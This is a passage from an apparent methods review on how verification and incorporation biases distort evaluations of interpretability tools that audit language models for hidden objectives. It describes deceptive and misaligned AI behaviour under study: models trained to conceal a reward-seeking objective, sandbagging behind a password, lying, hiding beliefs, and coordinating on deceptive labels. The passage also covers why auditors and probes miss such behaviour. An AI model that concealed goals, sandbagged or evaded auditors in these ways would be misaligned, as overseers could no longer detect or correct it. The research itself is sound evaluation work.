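Testing a feature on new prompts is not enough, because any lasting difference between the two models, such as writing style, would still separate them. Testing it on new models helps a great deal. With three misaligned and three ordinary models, an irrelevant feature would be higher in every misaligned model than in any ordinary one only one time in 20. But if the researchers searched all 20,000 features again on those six models, about 1,000 irrelevant ones could pass by chance.

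Incorporation is most tempting when the feature is active in a new model that behaves well. The researchers might say that the model is misaligned but hasn't shown it yet. They could be right, but if the feature is their only evidence, they have no way to count its activation as a false alarm.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. Their method learned roughly 229,000 features to capture the difference, so each feature reflects a change from the training. When a language model classified a sample of 7,000, it judged only 8.6% to be directly related to reasoning. About 37% concerned technical content, and 48% looked like features of any language model. The study was about reasoning, not misalignment, but if misalignment training had similarly broad effects, a feature that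 distinguishes a misaligned model would often have little to do with misalignment.

Hu and colleagues then used attribution graphs to trace hesitation, such as the model writing "wait", to about 5,600 features. Removing these features cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses. Response length can be measured without looking at the features, so the measure of success is independent of the method that found them. The result is good evidence that the features contribute to hesitation, but it doesn't show how accurately they detect it.

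A test is much weaker when researchers use the same intervention to find a set of components, often called a circuit, and to score it. Suppose they remove each of 1,000 components in turn, keep the 50 whose removal does the most damage, and report that damage as evidence for the circuit. If no component mattered and the measured effects varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, those 50 would still have an average effect of about two points, which would fall to about zero on new prompts.

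Testing on new prompts removes this circular selection. It shows that the components matter, but not that the researchers are right about what those components do. A better test checks a specific result that the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed a feature thought to represent Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that answer.

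### How automated scoring of labels works

When one language model has labelled a feature, researchers commonly use another to score the label. The whole process has five steps:

1. Researchers run the model under study on a large body of text and record where a feature is active.
2. They show some of the texts that activate it to a language model, called the explainer, which writes a label.
3. They give the label to a second language model, the scorer, with a mixture of texts that did and did not activate the feature.
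4. The scorer uses the label to predict which texts activated the feature.
5. The researchers compare these predictions with the recorded activations.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of the score. In the detection version, the scorer judges whole texts. In the fuzzing version, it decides whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activated the feature. The third version measures the similarity between the label and each text numerically, so it needs no scorer. Guessing gives 0.5 on all three.

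In diagnostic terms, the index test is the scorer's application of the label, the target condition is that the feature is active, and the reference standard is the recorded activation. No label can change that record, so there is no incorporation bias even if one model is both explainer and scorer.

If the explainer and scorer share a model, they may also understand a phrase in the same unusual way, and a label that misleads people would then score well. Having people make the predictions could reveal this. Kim and colleagues describe automated labelling as self-referential and cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

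Detection scores also depend on which texts are used. Hu and colleagues got scores of 0.82 to 0.84 on the texts that activated their features most strongly, but 0.69 to 0.73 on a uniform sample of activating texts. Both results are valid, but the lower scores are the relevant ones for understanding what a feature does across its normal range.

Random texts also make it hard to spot a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about coffee, but its label is "drinks". All 50 activating texts fit the label. Of 50 random texts that don't activate the feature, perhaps one mentions a drink, so the scorer classifies about 99 of the 100 texts correctly. But if half of all texts about drinks are about something other than coffee, the feature's sensitivity for drinks is only 50%.

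Even a perfect score shows only that a label describes when a feature is active, not that the feature detects a behaviour. Imagine a feature labelled "deception" that responds to stories about liars. A scorer using this label might correctly predict whether the feature is active in 95 of 100 texts. The feature might still be a very poor lie detector, active in only five of 100 transcripts in which the model itself lies, because the others contain no talk of lying.

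### Labels judged against other labels

Some studies score new labels against existing labels rather than against activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction, without seeing any text that activates it. The labels used for training and testing both come from Neuronpedia's catalogue. The score, Reference Agreement, is the share of test features for which a language model judges that the new label agrees with the Neuronpedia label.

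The default version agreed with the catalogue on 56% of 1,000 features with especially good reference labels, drawn from across the autoencoder. It agreed on 80.5% of 200 similarly well-labelled features from the start of the autoencoder's list. Other versions scored much lower, down to 4%.

This isn't incorporation, because the catalogue's labels already existed and the new tool could not change them. The researchers also tested the tool only on features it had not trained on. But like a probe trained on judges' labels, the tool may learn the catalogue's mistakes, and the score will then count them as successes. If the tool produces a better label than the catalogue's, the score may count that as a failure.

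Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reference labels does not establish correctness, since those labels are guesses from activating texts. They filter out labels that look vague or poorly supported, which should reduce the problem. But the filter relies on the same kind of evidence as the labels, so it is unlikely to remove a label that fits only the most strongly activating texts. Filtering also limits the scores to features that are easy to label.

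Human reviewers can avoid depending on language models, but only if they form their own view. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers judge features from a sparse autoencoder, using an interface that showed activating texts, three automatic labels and the labels' scores. Two of them studied the texts first, while the third began with a summary of the automatic labels.

The third reviewer read one feature's summary, "missing", found few texts that seemed to match it, and decided that the labels needed revision. Later, the reviewer noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the labels were good. The reviewer reversed two other decisions in a similar way, and Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring on the summary.

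This is review bias, and therefore incorporation bias in the broad sense. The size and direction of the effect are unclear. The first verdicts were harsher than the final ones, so anchoring did not simply make the labels look good. The final verdicts might be corrections, or the reviewer might have searched until the texts seemed to fit the labels. One reviewer and three features are too few to tell which. A reviewer has to see a label to judge it, but can write an independent description first.

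The study's own reference standard has a related weakness. For 233 features, Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers each assigned a category using the evidence in the interface. The researcher then read the model's reasons and chose the final category. Neither saw the reviewers' verdicts, so the reference standard did not incorporate them. But the interface displayed the automatic scores, and one of the methods being compared used only fixed cut-offs, mostly on those scores, so it could have benefited from incorporation bias.

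The automatic method still came last on Kim and colleagues' measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and averages the result over five categories. It got 0.36, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for individual reviewers and 0.62 for the three reviewers together. It also judged 58% of the features with no coherent pattern to be well explained. Any bias from the displayed scores would probably have helped the automatic method, so its real disadvantage may be larger. The reviewers' accuracy is less certain, because they and the researcher who set the standard all relied on the same texts, labels and scores.

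## When both biases are present

Avoiding one of these biases can introduce the other. Researchers who score a tool only on the cases that got the best check risk partial verification bias. They can avoid this by using a verdict that exists for every case, but they then risk incorporation bias if the tool helped produce that verdict.

Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, simulated this choice for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The index test measures 14-3-3, a protein in spinal fluid. Autopsy is the best reference standard, but few suspected patients have one. While a patient is alive, doctors use a composite reference standard that requires rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three diagnostic tests.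 The 14-3-3 test has been one of those three since 1998.

### Three reference standards for one marker

Karch and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which patients have the disease:

- autopsy alone, leaving out everyone who did not have one
- the composite for everyone
- the "best available" standard, meaning autopsy for those who had one and the composite for the rest.

The simulation covered 378 scenarios, which varied the prevalence of the disease, the accuracy of the marker and the composite, and the autopsy rates. Each scenario had 5,000 patients, about as many as doctors refer to the German reference centre in a year, and ran 10,000 times. The simulation treated autopsy as always correct and set the correlation between the marker and the composite at 0.8, based on the centre's records.

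In the scenario they consider most realistic, 500 of the 5,000 patients have the disease. The marker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the composite scores 90% on both. The other 4,500 patients divide as follows:

| Patients without the disease | Number | Autopsy rate | Autopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and composite positive | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Only marker positive | 950 | 60% | 570 |
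| Only composite positive | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Both negative | 3,100 | 20% | 620 |

The marker gives 1,350 false positives, and 730 of those patients have an autopsy. It gives 3,150 true negatives, but only 650 of those patients have one. Measured against autopsy, the marker's specificity is therefore 650/1,380, or 47%, when the true figure is 70%.

The composite shifts specificity the other way. It wrongly gives a diagnosis to the 400 patients who are positive on both, so the marker's false alarms in those patients count as correct detections. Recalculating all three comparisons from the scenario's settings gives roughly these figures:

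| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 70% |
| Autopsy alone | 91% | 47% |
| Composite for everyone | 92% | 76% |
| Best available | 93% | 74% |

Karch and colleagues put the overestimates in the last two rows at about five points each. The best available standard corrects the composite's mistakes only in patients who had an autopsy, so 240 of the 400 false alarms that the marker and the composite share still count as correct detections.

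Across all the scenarios, specificity was 7 to 24 points too low when measured against autopsy, up to 20 points too high against the composite, and up to 10 points too high against the best available standard.

Sensitivity against the composite was less predictable. It was too high in more than three-quarters of the scenarios, but the error ranged from 26 points too low to 24 points too high. It tended to be too low when the marker's specificity was high. Suppose the marker's specificity in the scenario above were 90% instead of 70%. The composite would still wrongly diagnose 450 patients, but the marker would be negative in about 200 of them instead of 50. Those correct results would count as misses, so apparent sensitivity would fall to about 76%.

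None of the three standards gives accurate estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. Karch and colleagues recommend using autopsy alone to estimate sensitivity and the best available standard to estimate specificity.

### When disagreement triggers the check

In ordinary partial verification, a positive test makes the check more likely. Karch and colleagues assumed that autopsies also become more common when the marker disagrees with the composite, because the diagnosis is then in doubt. They call the result "discordant" partial verification bias.

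The two patterns can be separated by changing the autopsy rates in the same scenario:

| Who has an autopsy | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of marker-positive patients, 20% of the rest | 95% | 54% |
| 60% of patients with discordant results, 20% of the rest | 84% | 50% |
| The scenario's own rates, which combine the two | 91% | 47% |

Both patterns make the estimated specificity too low. Of the marker's 1,350 false positives, 950 are discordant, because the composite usually gets those patients right. Only 50 of the marker's 3,150 true negatives are discordant. Extra autopsies for discordant results therefore include many of the marker's false positives and few of its true negatives.

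Checking positive results more often makes the marker look more sensitive, but checking disagreements more often makes it look less so, because the composite detects nearly half of the patients the marker misses and these count as disagreements. At the scenario's rates, about 41% of the patients the marker detects have an autopsy, compared with 38% of those it misses, so the sensitivity estimate is nearly right.

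Karch and colleagues instead say that sensitivity is unbiased because it depends only on patients who truly have the disease, and because autopsy moves none of them to another cell of the table. But both points also hold for ordinary partial verification, which does inflate sensitivity. The cancellation is a better explanation, and it means that the result depends on the autopsy rates. Anyone who follows the advice to estimate sensitivity from autopsies needs some reason to think that detected and missed patients have autopsies about equally often. Even in the simulation, where the errors were small, the samples were so large that the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 74% of the time.

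Some cervical screening studies verify only the discordant results. This resembles discrepant analysis, except that these studies don't check the concordant cases at all.

The bias may already have affected a published comparison. Early studies of 14-3-3 put its specificity at 90–100%, while later ones ranged from 40% to 95%. The 40% came from a 2012 comparison of 14-3-3 with tau, another spinal-fluid protein, in which Hamlin and colleagues counted only patients who had an autopsy. Doctors and families had learned the 14-3-3 result but not the tau result, so only 14-3-3 could directly influence the decision to have an autopsy. Karch and colleagues point out that if the true specificity of 14-3-3 was 70%, a replacement with a specificity of 50% would have looked better than 14-3-3. Switching to it could have led doctors in Germany to treat about 1,000 more patients a year as having an incurable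 disease, when some had a treatable condition.

This is plausible, but the 70% is an assumption. Annual referrals to the German centre rose from about 200 to 6,000, so the mix of patients changed and the marker's specificity may really have fallen. Tau's figure may also have been too low if tau tends to be high in the same patients as 14-3-3.

### How large the biases are in medical studies

Researchers estimate how much these biases matter in practice by comparing published studies that have a flaw with studies of the same test that do not. They usually report a relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in the flawed studies divided by the ratio in the others. A value of 1.4 means the flawed studies report odds ratios 40% higher on average.

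*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) covers 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* lists its results beside those of Lijmer and colleagues, who examined 184 studies in 1999. *Methodological bias and variation of systematic reviews on diagnostic test accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2016) covers 550 studies from 23 meta-analyses. The table gives each ratio with its 95% confidence interval.

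| Flaw | Lijmer 1999 | Rutjes 2006 | Li 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial verification | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | No significant effect |
| Differential verification | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | No significant effect |
| Incorporation | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | 2.4 (1.2–4.6) |
| Lack of blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) | No significant effect |

The ratios near 1 for partial verification do not rule out bias because, as Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge, opposite errors in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in the diagnostic odds ratio.

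The effect can be much larger in a single study. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes work by Miller and colleagues on a heart scan whose result influences whether doctors examine the coronary arteries directly. Among patients who had the direct examination, the scan's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 13%. A standard correction for partial verification changed these figures to 65% and 67%. The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced whom doctors examined, and de Groot and colleagues explain that the study's own data cannot confirm this. The exact corrected figures are therefore uncertain, but only a large departure from that assumption would make a shift of this size disappear.

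The evidence that differential verification inflates accuracy is somewhat better, since both earlier analyses point the same way. Lijmer and colleagues' interval is probably too narrow, because they assumed that a flaw has the same effect in every meta-analysis. Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary and got a wider interval, even though they included more studies.

Incorporation bias has received less attention. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004) listed it among the problems for which evidence was lacking. Two years later, Rutjes and colleagues found only 24 studies with the flaw. Their interval ranges from odds ratios 30% lower than in other studies to nearly three times as high.

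The 2016 estimate of 2.4 also has problems, although its interval excludes 1. Only 35 of the 550 studies lacked a clearly independent reference standard, and the analysis treated "unclear" the same as "no". The same model estimates that an inaccurate reference standard makes the diagnostic odds ratio about 50 times smaller, based on just 21 studies. An effect that large is hard to believe, which casts some doubt on the model's other results.

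The Creutzfeldt–Jakob scenario gives a similar value for incorporation. The marker's true diagnostic odds ratio is 21. Measured against the composite, it rises to about 37, or 1.8 times the true value. Measured against autopsy, it falls to about 9, or 0.4 times the true value. Discordant verification can therefore lower the odds ratio, while ordinary partial verification does not change it. An analysis that pools the two kinds of verification may show little effect from either.

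The direction of incorporation bias is better established than its size, and the evidence for the direction comes more from reasoning about the design than from these comparisons. A team can't use the table's 1.4 or 2.4 to correct its own results.

### A model audit with the same structure

Suppose a developer audits many models. For each one, a panel gives an overall verdict based on an interpretability tool's result and behavioural tests. A few models then get a much longer investigation, mostly those where the tool and the tests disagree.

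In an audit, the tool corresponds to the spinal-fluid marker, the panel's verdict to the composite, and the long investigation to autopsy. Karch and colleagues simulated patients, not AI systems, so their figures do not carry over to audits. But the analogy suggests that the tool's specificity would look too low if we counted only the long investigations, and too high if we relied on the panel.

The running example shows roughly how far apart the answers could be. It has 1,000 transcripts and a behavioural check that finds 70% of the deceptive ones with no false alarms.

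| What the team scores the tool against | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 90% |
| Deep investigation, at the simulation's autopsy rates | 59% | 75% |
| Deep investigation of every disagreement and nothing else | 39% | 0% |
| A verdict of "deceptive" if either the tool or the check is positive | 84% | 100% |

In the third row, specificity is zero because the check clears every honest transcript. An honest transcript is then puzzling only if the tool wrongly flagged it, so the investigators see all the tool's false alarms and none of its correct negatives. They might reasonably conclude that the tool is useless.

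Several of the simulation's assumptions may not hold for audits. In the simulation, at least 20% of every group of patients had an autopsy, but a developer may never investigate a model closely when all the evidence suggests it is fine. If so, the investigations provide no information about how often such models have hidden objectives.

The simulation also made autopsy depend only on the marker and the composite. Karch and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, because younger patients are more likely both to have the disease and to have an autopsy. A developer might similarly investigate its most capable models more often, and those models might be more likely to have hidden objectives.

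The correlation of 0.8 reflects a marker that strongly influences the diagnosis. Karch and colleagues say their results do not cover less influential components, such as one with a correlation of 0.5. A panel might give an interpretability tool much less weight than this marker has, or defer to it almost completely. The composite for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease is at least a published rule, so outsiders can see how it uses the marker. If a panel uses its own judgement, even its members may not know how much the tool influenced them.

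With 40 audited models instead of 5,000 patients, chance could easily hide a bias of 20 points or produce an apparent one. The models may also be related, which would make the effective sample even smaller. The bias from the panel's verdict depends on the prevalence of hidden objectives, which is unknown. When few models have a hidden objective, false alarms shared by the tool and the panel can outnumber the true detections.

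The least safe assumption is that the deepest check is never wrong. Investigators who start from the tool's result may follow its leads and wrongly agree with it. Suppose they confirm half of the tool's false alarms that they examine in the second row of the table. Apparent specificity then rises from 75% to 86%, close to the true 90%, while apparent sensitivity rises from 59% to 74%. The specificity estimate improves only because incorporation bias offsets part of the verification bias. The sensitivity estimate was nearly right before and is now much too high.

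## What testbeds with planted behaviours settle

Researchers can avoid relying on a fallible investigation by planting the behaviour themselves, because they then know the answer before anyone runs the tool.

Suppose a builder trains a hidden objective into 20 of 40 copies of a model, gives the other 20 harmless training, and records which are which. An interpretability tool is then tested on all 40. The record covers all 40 models, whether or not the tool flags them, so there is no partial verification. It is the same kind of record for each model, so there is no differential verification. The builder wrote it before the test, so the tool cannot have influenced it, which rules out incorporation. The tool's sensitivity is the share of the 20 models with the objective that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other 20 that it does not flag.

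### One model and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that the successful teams inspected active features from a sparse autoencoder.

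Because the teams were blinded, they could not read the answer into an ambiguous feature. Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four examined the same model, which is a single case, so the result does not show that such an audit would find 75% of hidden objectives. Features were also only one of several techniques, so the result measures what a team can do with all of the techniques together.

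### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger testbed from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. For each combination, they used two separate methods to train the model not to admit the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

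The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in 12 of the 13 configurations, use one additional tool. It then submitted up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a description of the behaviour, counted the audit as a success if any guess captured it. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
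|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's text. In text completion, the model continues a raw document instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues an answer whose opening words the auditor chose.

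The five white-box tools, which use activations, helped only on the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

In one case, the agent found a model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features from a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, a kind of activation verbaliser that answers questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

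All these figures measure an agent and its tool together, and a better agent might do more with the same tool. For example, the agent never used the simple version of text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. The 896 audits per configuration also cover only 56 models and 14 behaviours.

### Testing on models with nothing to find

All 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent's instructions state this and encourage it to submit close to ten guesses if it has the evidence. It therefore cannot report that a model has no planted behaviour, and there is no penalty for a wrong guess. An agent that knew the list of behaviours could name the same ten for every model and succeed in 71% of audits (10/14) without examining any of them. The real agent did not have the list, but the example shows why a success rate under these rules does not measure specificity.

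The existing audits could still give a partial answer. Only four of the models were trained to flatter, so a guess of "flattery" for any of the other 52 could count as a false alarm for that behaviour. Counting these would not show how often the agent reports a planted behaviour in an ordinary model. The count would also be slightly unfair to the agent, because the original Llama may already flatter people.

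Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included models with nothing to find, which they note as a difference from the game run by Marks and colleagues. Sandbagging means concealing abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The others were benign but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an auditor. A second team, not told which were which, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

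| | Sandbagging | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 3 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 0 |

The auditors were right about only one of the five models. Probes for deception correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms because of the odd habits. In a second phase, when the auditors could also train the models, they were right about two of the five.

Taylor and colleagues say they have too few models to estimate detection rates. A method with a true specificity of 50% would flag all three benign models one time in eight. An opposing team had also designed the benign models to cause false alarms, so specificity on ordinary models may be much higher. Still, an evaluation without benign models would have recorded one success in two attempts and missed the main problem, which was the false alarms.

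After the game, the two teams tried more techniques together, knowing which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that success under these conditions is weak evidence that the auditors could have won. Someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer.

### How the biases return

Training does not always produce the intended behaviour, so builders have to check that the planting worked. If they use the tool being tested for this check, they lose the main advantage of a testbed.

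Suppose a builder successfully plants a behaviour in 50 models. An interpretability tool flags 30 of them, and a behavioural test confirms the behaviour in 40. Their errors are independent, so 24 models are positive on both.

| Models the builder keeps | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 30/50 = 60% |
| The 40 that the behavioural test confirms | 24/40 = 60% |
| The 46 that either one confirms | 30/46 = 65% |
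| The 30 that the tool confirms | 30/30 = 100% |

In the last row, discarding the other 20 models is partial verification. If the builder instead decides that planting failed in those 20 and counts them as clean, this is incorporation, and specificity will also be too high.

Relying on the behavioural test is much safer, but it may still introduce bias. The tool probably does better on models that show the behaviour strongly, and a behavioural test is also most likely to confirm the behaviour in those models.

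Neither of the larger testbeds used an interpretability tool to confirm that the models had the planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had a language model score the responses. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

#### Graders who know the answer

A grader has to know the planted behaviour to decide whether a guess is right, but this knowledge becomes a problem when the same grader also interprets the tool's raw output. To tune their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the output next to the true behaviour and asked whether the output would help an auditor who did not know the behaviour. This is test review bias, because knowing the behaviour can make a vague output look informative.

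One of their models writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. One of its sparse autoencoder features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This looks like a strong clue to anyone who knows the answer, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. That is probably true, and it means that scores from graders who know the answer overstate how useful a tool is in a real audit. The success rates above avoid this problem because the agent had to guess without knowing the answer.

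Szablewski and colleagues scored activation oracles and steering by having one language model guess the planted behaviour from the output and another compare the guess with the truth. For two methods that translate activations into likely words, they directly measured how much probability went to words related to the planted behaviour. This second score shows that relevant information is present, but not that an auditor would notice it.

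AuditBench also involved some circular selection, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned settings on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the main results. The 12 included the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, so its improvement from 1 to 8 successes may be overstated. Tuning is less likely to explain the overall gain on the easiest models, because half of the 12 had learned their behaviour from conversations, and white-box tools gave no clear gain on such models.

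#### When training produces something else

A training record shows which behaviour the builder tried to plant, not whether the model learned it. Suppose the planting fails in 10 of 50 models, but the builder counts all 50 as having the behaviour. A tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% will flag 24 of the 40 successes and one of the 10 failures. Its apparent sensitivity is then 25/50, or 50%, because the nine failures it correctly left unflagged are counted as misses.

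Training can also produce behaviours that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them the model had continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported the invented replies would have been correct but received no credit.

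They found the problem by reading transcripts of the agent's own audits, so a side effect the agent never triggered could remain. The same uncertainty affects clean models, because a builder knows that nobody planted a behaviour in them but not that they have no undesirable behaviour.

### The method of planting affects the result

Even a testbed free of both biases can give figures that apply only to behaviours planted in the same way. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 planted behaviours.

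Some of that gap could arise because certain training methods produce stronger behaviour. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each method until the models showed the behaviour about equally often. With few exceptions, each model's rate was within six percentage points of that of a reference model with the same planted behaviour.

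The tools still did much better on some models than on others. No training method consistently produced the behaviours that were easiest to detect. Behaviours were often among the hardest to detect when the researchers worked them into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. Behaviours learned by imitating another model organism were usually even harder to detect.

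Objectives that arise by accident would presumably also come from ordinary training data, so tests on models with behaviours added afterwards may overstate how well tools would find accidental ones. The evidence covers only simple behaviours in models with about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Szablewski and colleagues also reported sparse autoencoders only in an appendix because they found little valid signal from them, so averaging only the main results would give too favourable a picture of the tools.

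### Labels for strategic deception

People often want to use interpretability tools to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The label depends on what a model believes and intends, and a false statement alone is not enough to establish either.

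A misleading act can be a reflex, as when a threatened opossum plays dead, or it can depend on what the actor expects others to conclude, as when a poker player bluffs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be more like the opossum. Telling which kind of act it is requires experiments, such as checking whether the behaviour changes when the other party is obviously sceptical.

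A model may also be playing a role. One prompt from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Heidari and colleagues used, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. They chose this question because asking directly whether the prompts were realistic might have made them seem artificial.

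Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard, but it gave up its MASK roles almost every time it was asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case it was not lying.

This argument does not undermine results for behaviours that people can recognise in a model's output, such as flattery, but it limits what those results show about a model that deceives strategically.

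#### Model organisms as a workaround

Smith and colleagues initially hoped that model organisms would solve the problem, but came to think that most of it remains. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so training it to lie more often may only teach it to say false things by reflex. Researchers can instead try to plant a false belief by training the model on documents that treat the belief as true. This sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so they still have to find out what the model believes.

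Checking for the belief becomes harder if researchers then train the model to hide it, because the model will no longer state it when asked. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs with other visible effects. For example, a model that has learned to attribute a gender to a user may adapt its answers to that gender even if it will not name it. Without such an effect, researchers may be tempted to rely on an activation verbaliser's description of the belief, but this would introduce incorporation bias into any later test of that verbaliser.

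The builder of a sandbagging model has good evidence that it underperforms, because it does better when given the password. This improvement doesn't show whether the model has a strategy, and Taylor and colleagues call their models an imperfect proxy for sandbagging.

#### Reasoning traces as labels

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of these traces include a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such a statement good evidence of deception in current models. But if researchers label answers using only the traces, they will label a deceptive answer as honest whenever its trace contains no such statement.

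Suppose a model deceives in 100 of 1,000 transcripts and states its intention to deceive in 60 of those 100. Probe A responds to language about deceiving people, while probe B also detects much of the deception that the model never mentions. Neither probe flags any of the 900 honest transcripts.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated deception flagged | 57 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Unstated deception flagged | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
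| True sensitivity | 57% | 86% |
| Sensitivity against trace labels | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity against trace labels | 100% | 97% |

Probe B is far better, but probe A looks better on both measures because its errors are correlated with errors in the labels. Probe A and the labels miss the same 40 transcripts.

Smith and colleagues think that present models need written reasoning for their most sophisticated deception, so only a small share of deception would go unstated for now. They expect this to change if models can do more without writing, learn to encode their reasoning, or stop reasoning in ordinary language. Researchers would then most need a detector for unstated deception, where one tested only on stated deception would be least reliable.

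### Editing the prompt and running the model again

Smith and colleagues also consider studying deception that arises without being planted, but expect it to be at least as hard to label. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study natural behaviour without having to label beliefs or intentions. They ask whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model does, then make the edit to find out.

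Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The claim that renaming the parameters would change the behaviour is therefore true.

Karvonen and colleagues collected claims like this from real conversations. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. Half the claims in the final set were false, so a tool that made every edit look important would score badly. The experiment settles each claim without using an interpretability tool, so there is no incorporation bias. Every claim in the set has a result, so there is no partial verification either.

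They then had Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimate the probability that a claim about it was true, either from the text alone or with one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the area under the curve by between −0.012 and +0.004 across tools and settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was similar with predictors from two other companies.

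Karvonen and colleagues discarded many claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on several changes at once. Their filters did not use the tools' output, and the tools did not help on the unfiltered claims either. The researchers also left out edits with middling effects, which probably makes the task easier than predicting the effect of any edit. This matters less for comparing predictors, since every predictor was tested on the same claims.

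They contrast this result with tests on planted behaviours, where they say the same kinds of tools have clearly helped. Their explanation is that narrow training leaves traces of a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt, which an auditor can look for. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know which part matters. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the behaviour to that part for only 0.6% of the true claims. This explanation is plausible, but the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because white-box tools helped only modestly on the easiest models in AuditBench and made results worse on others.

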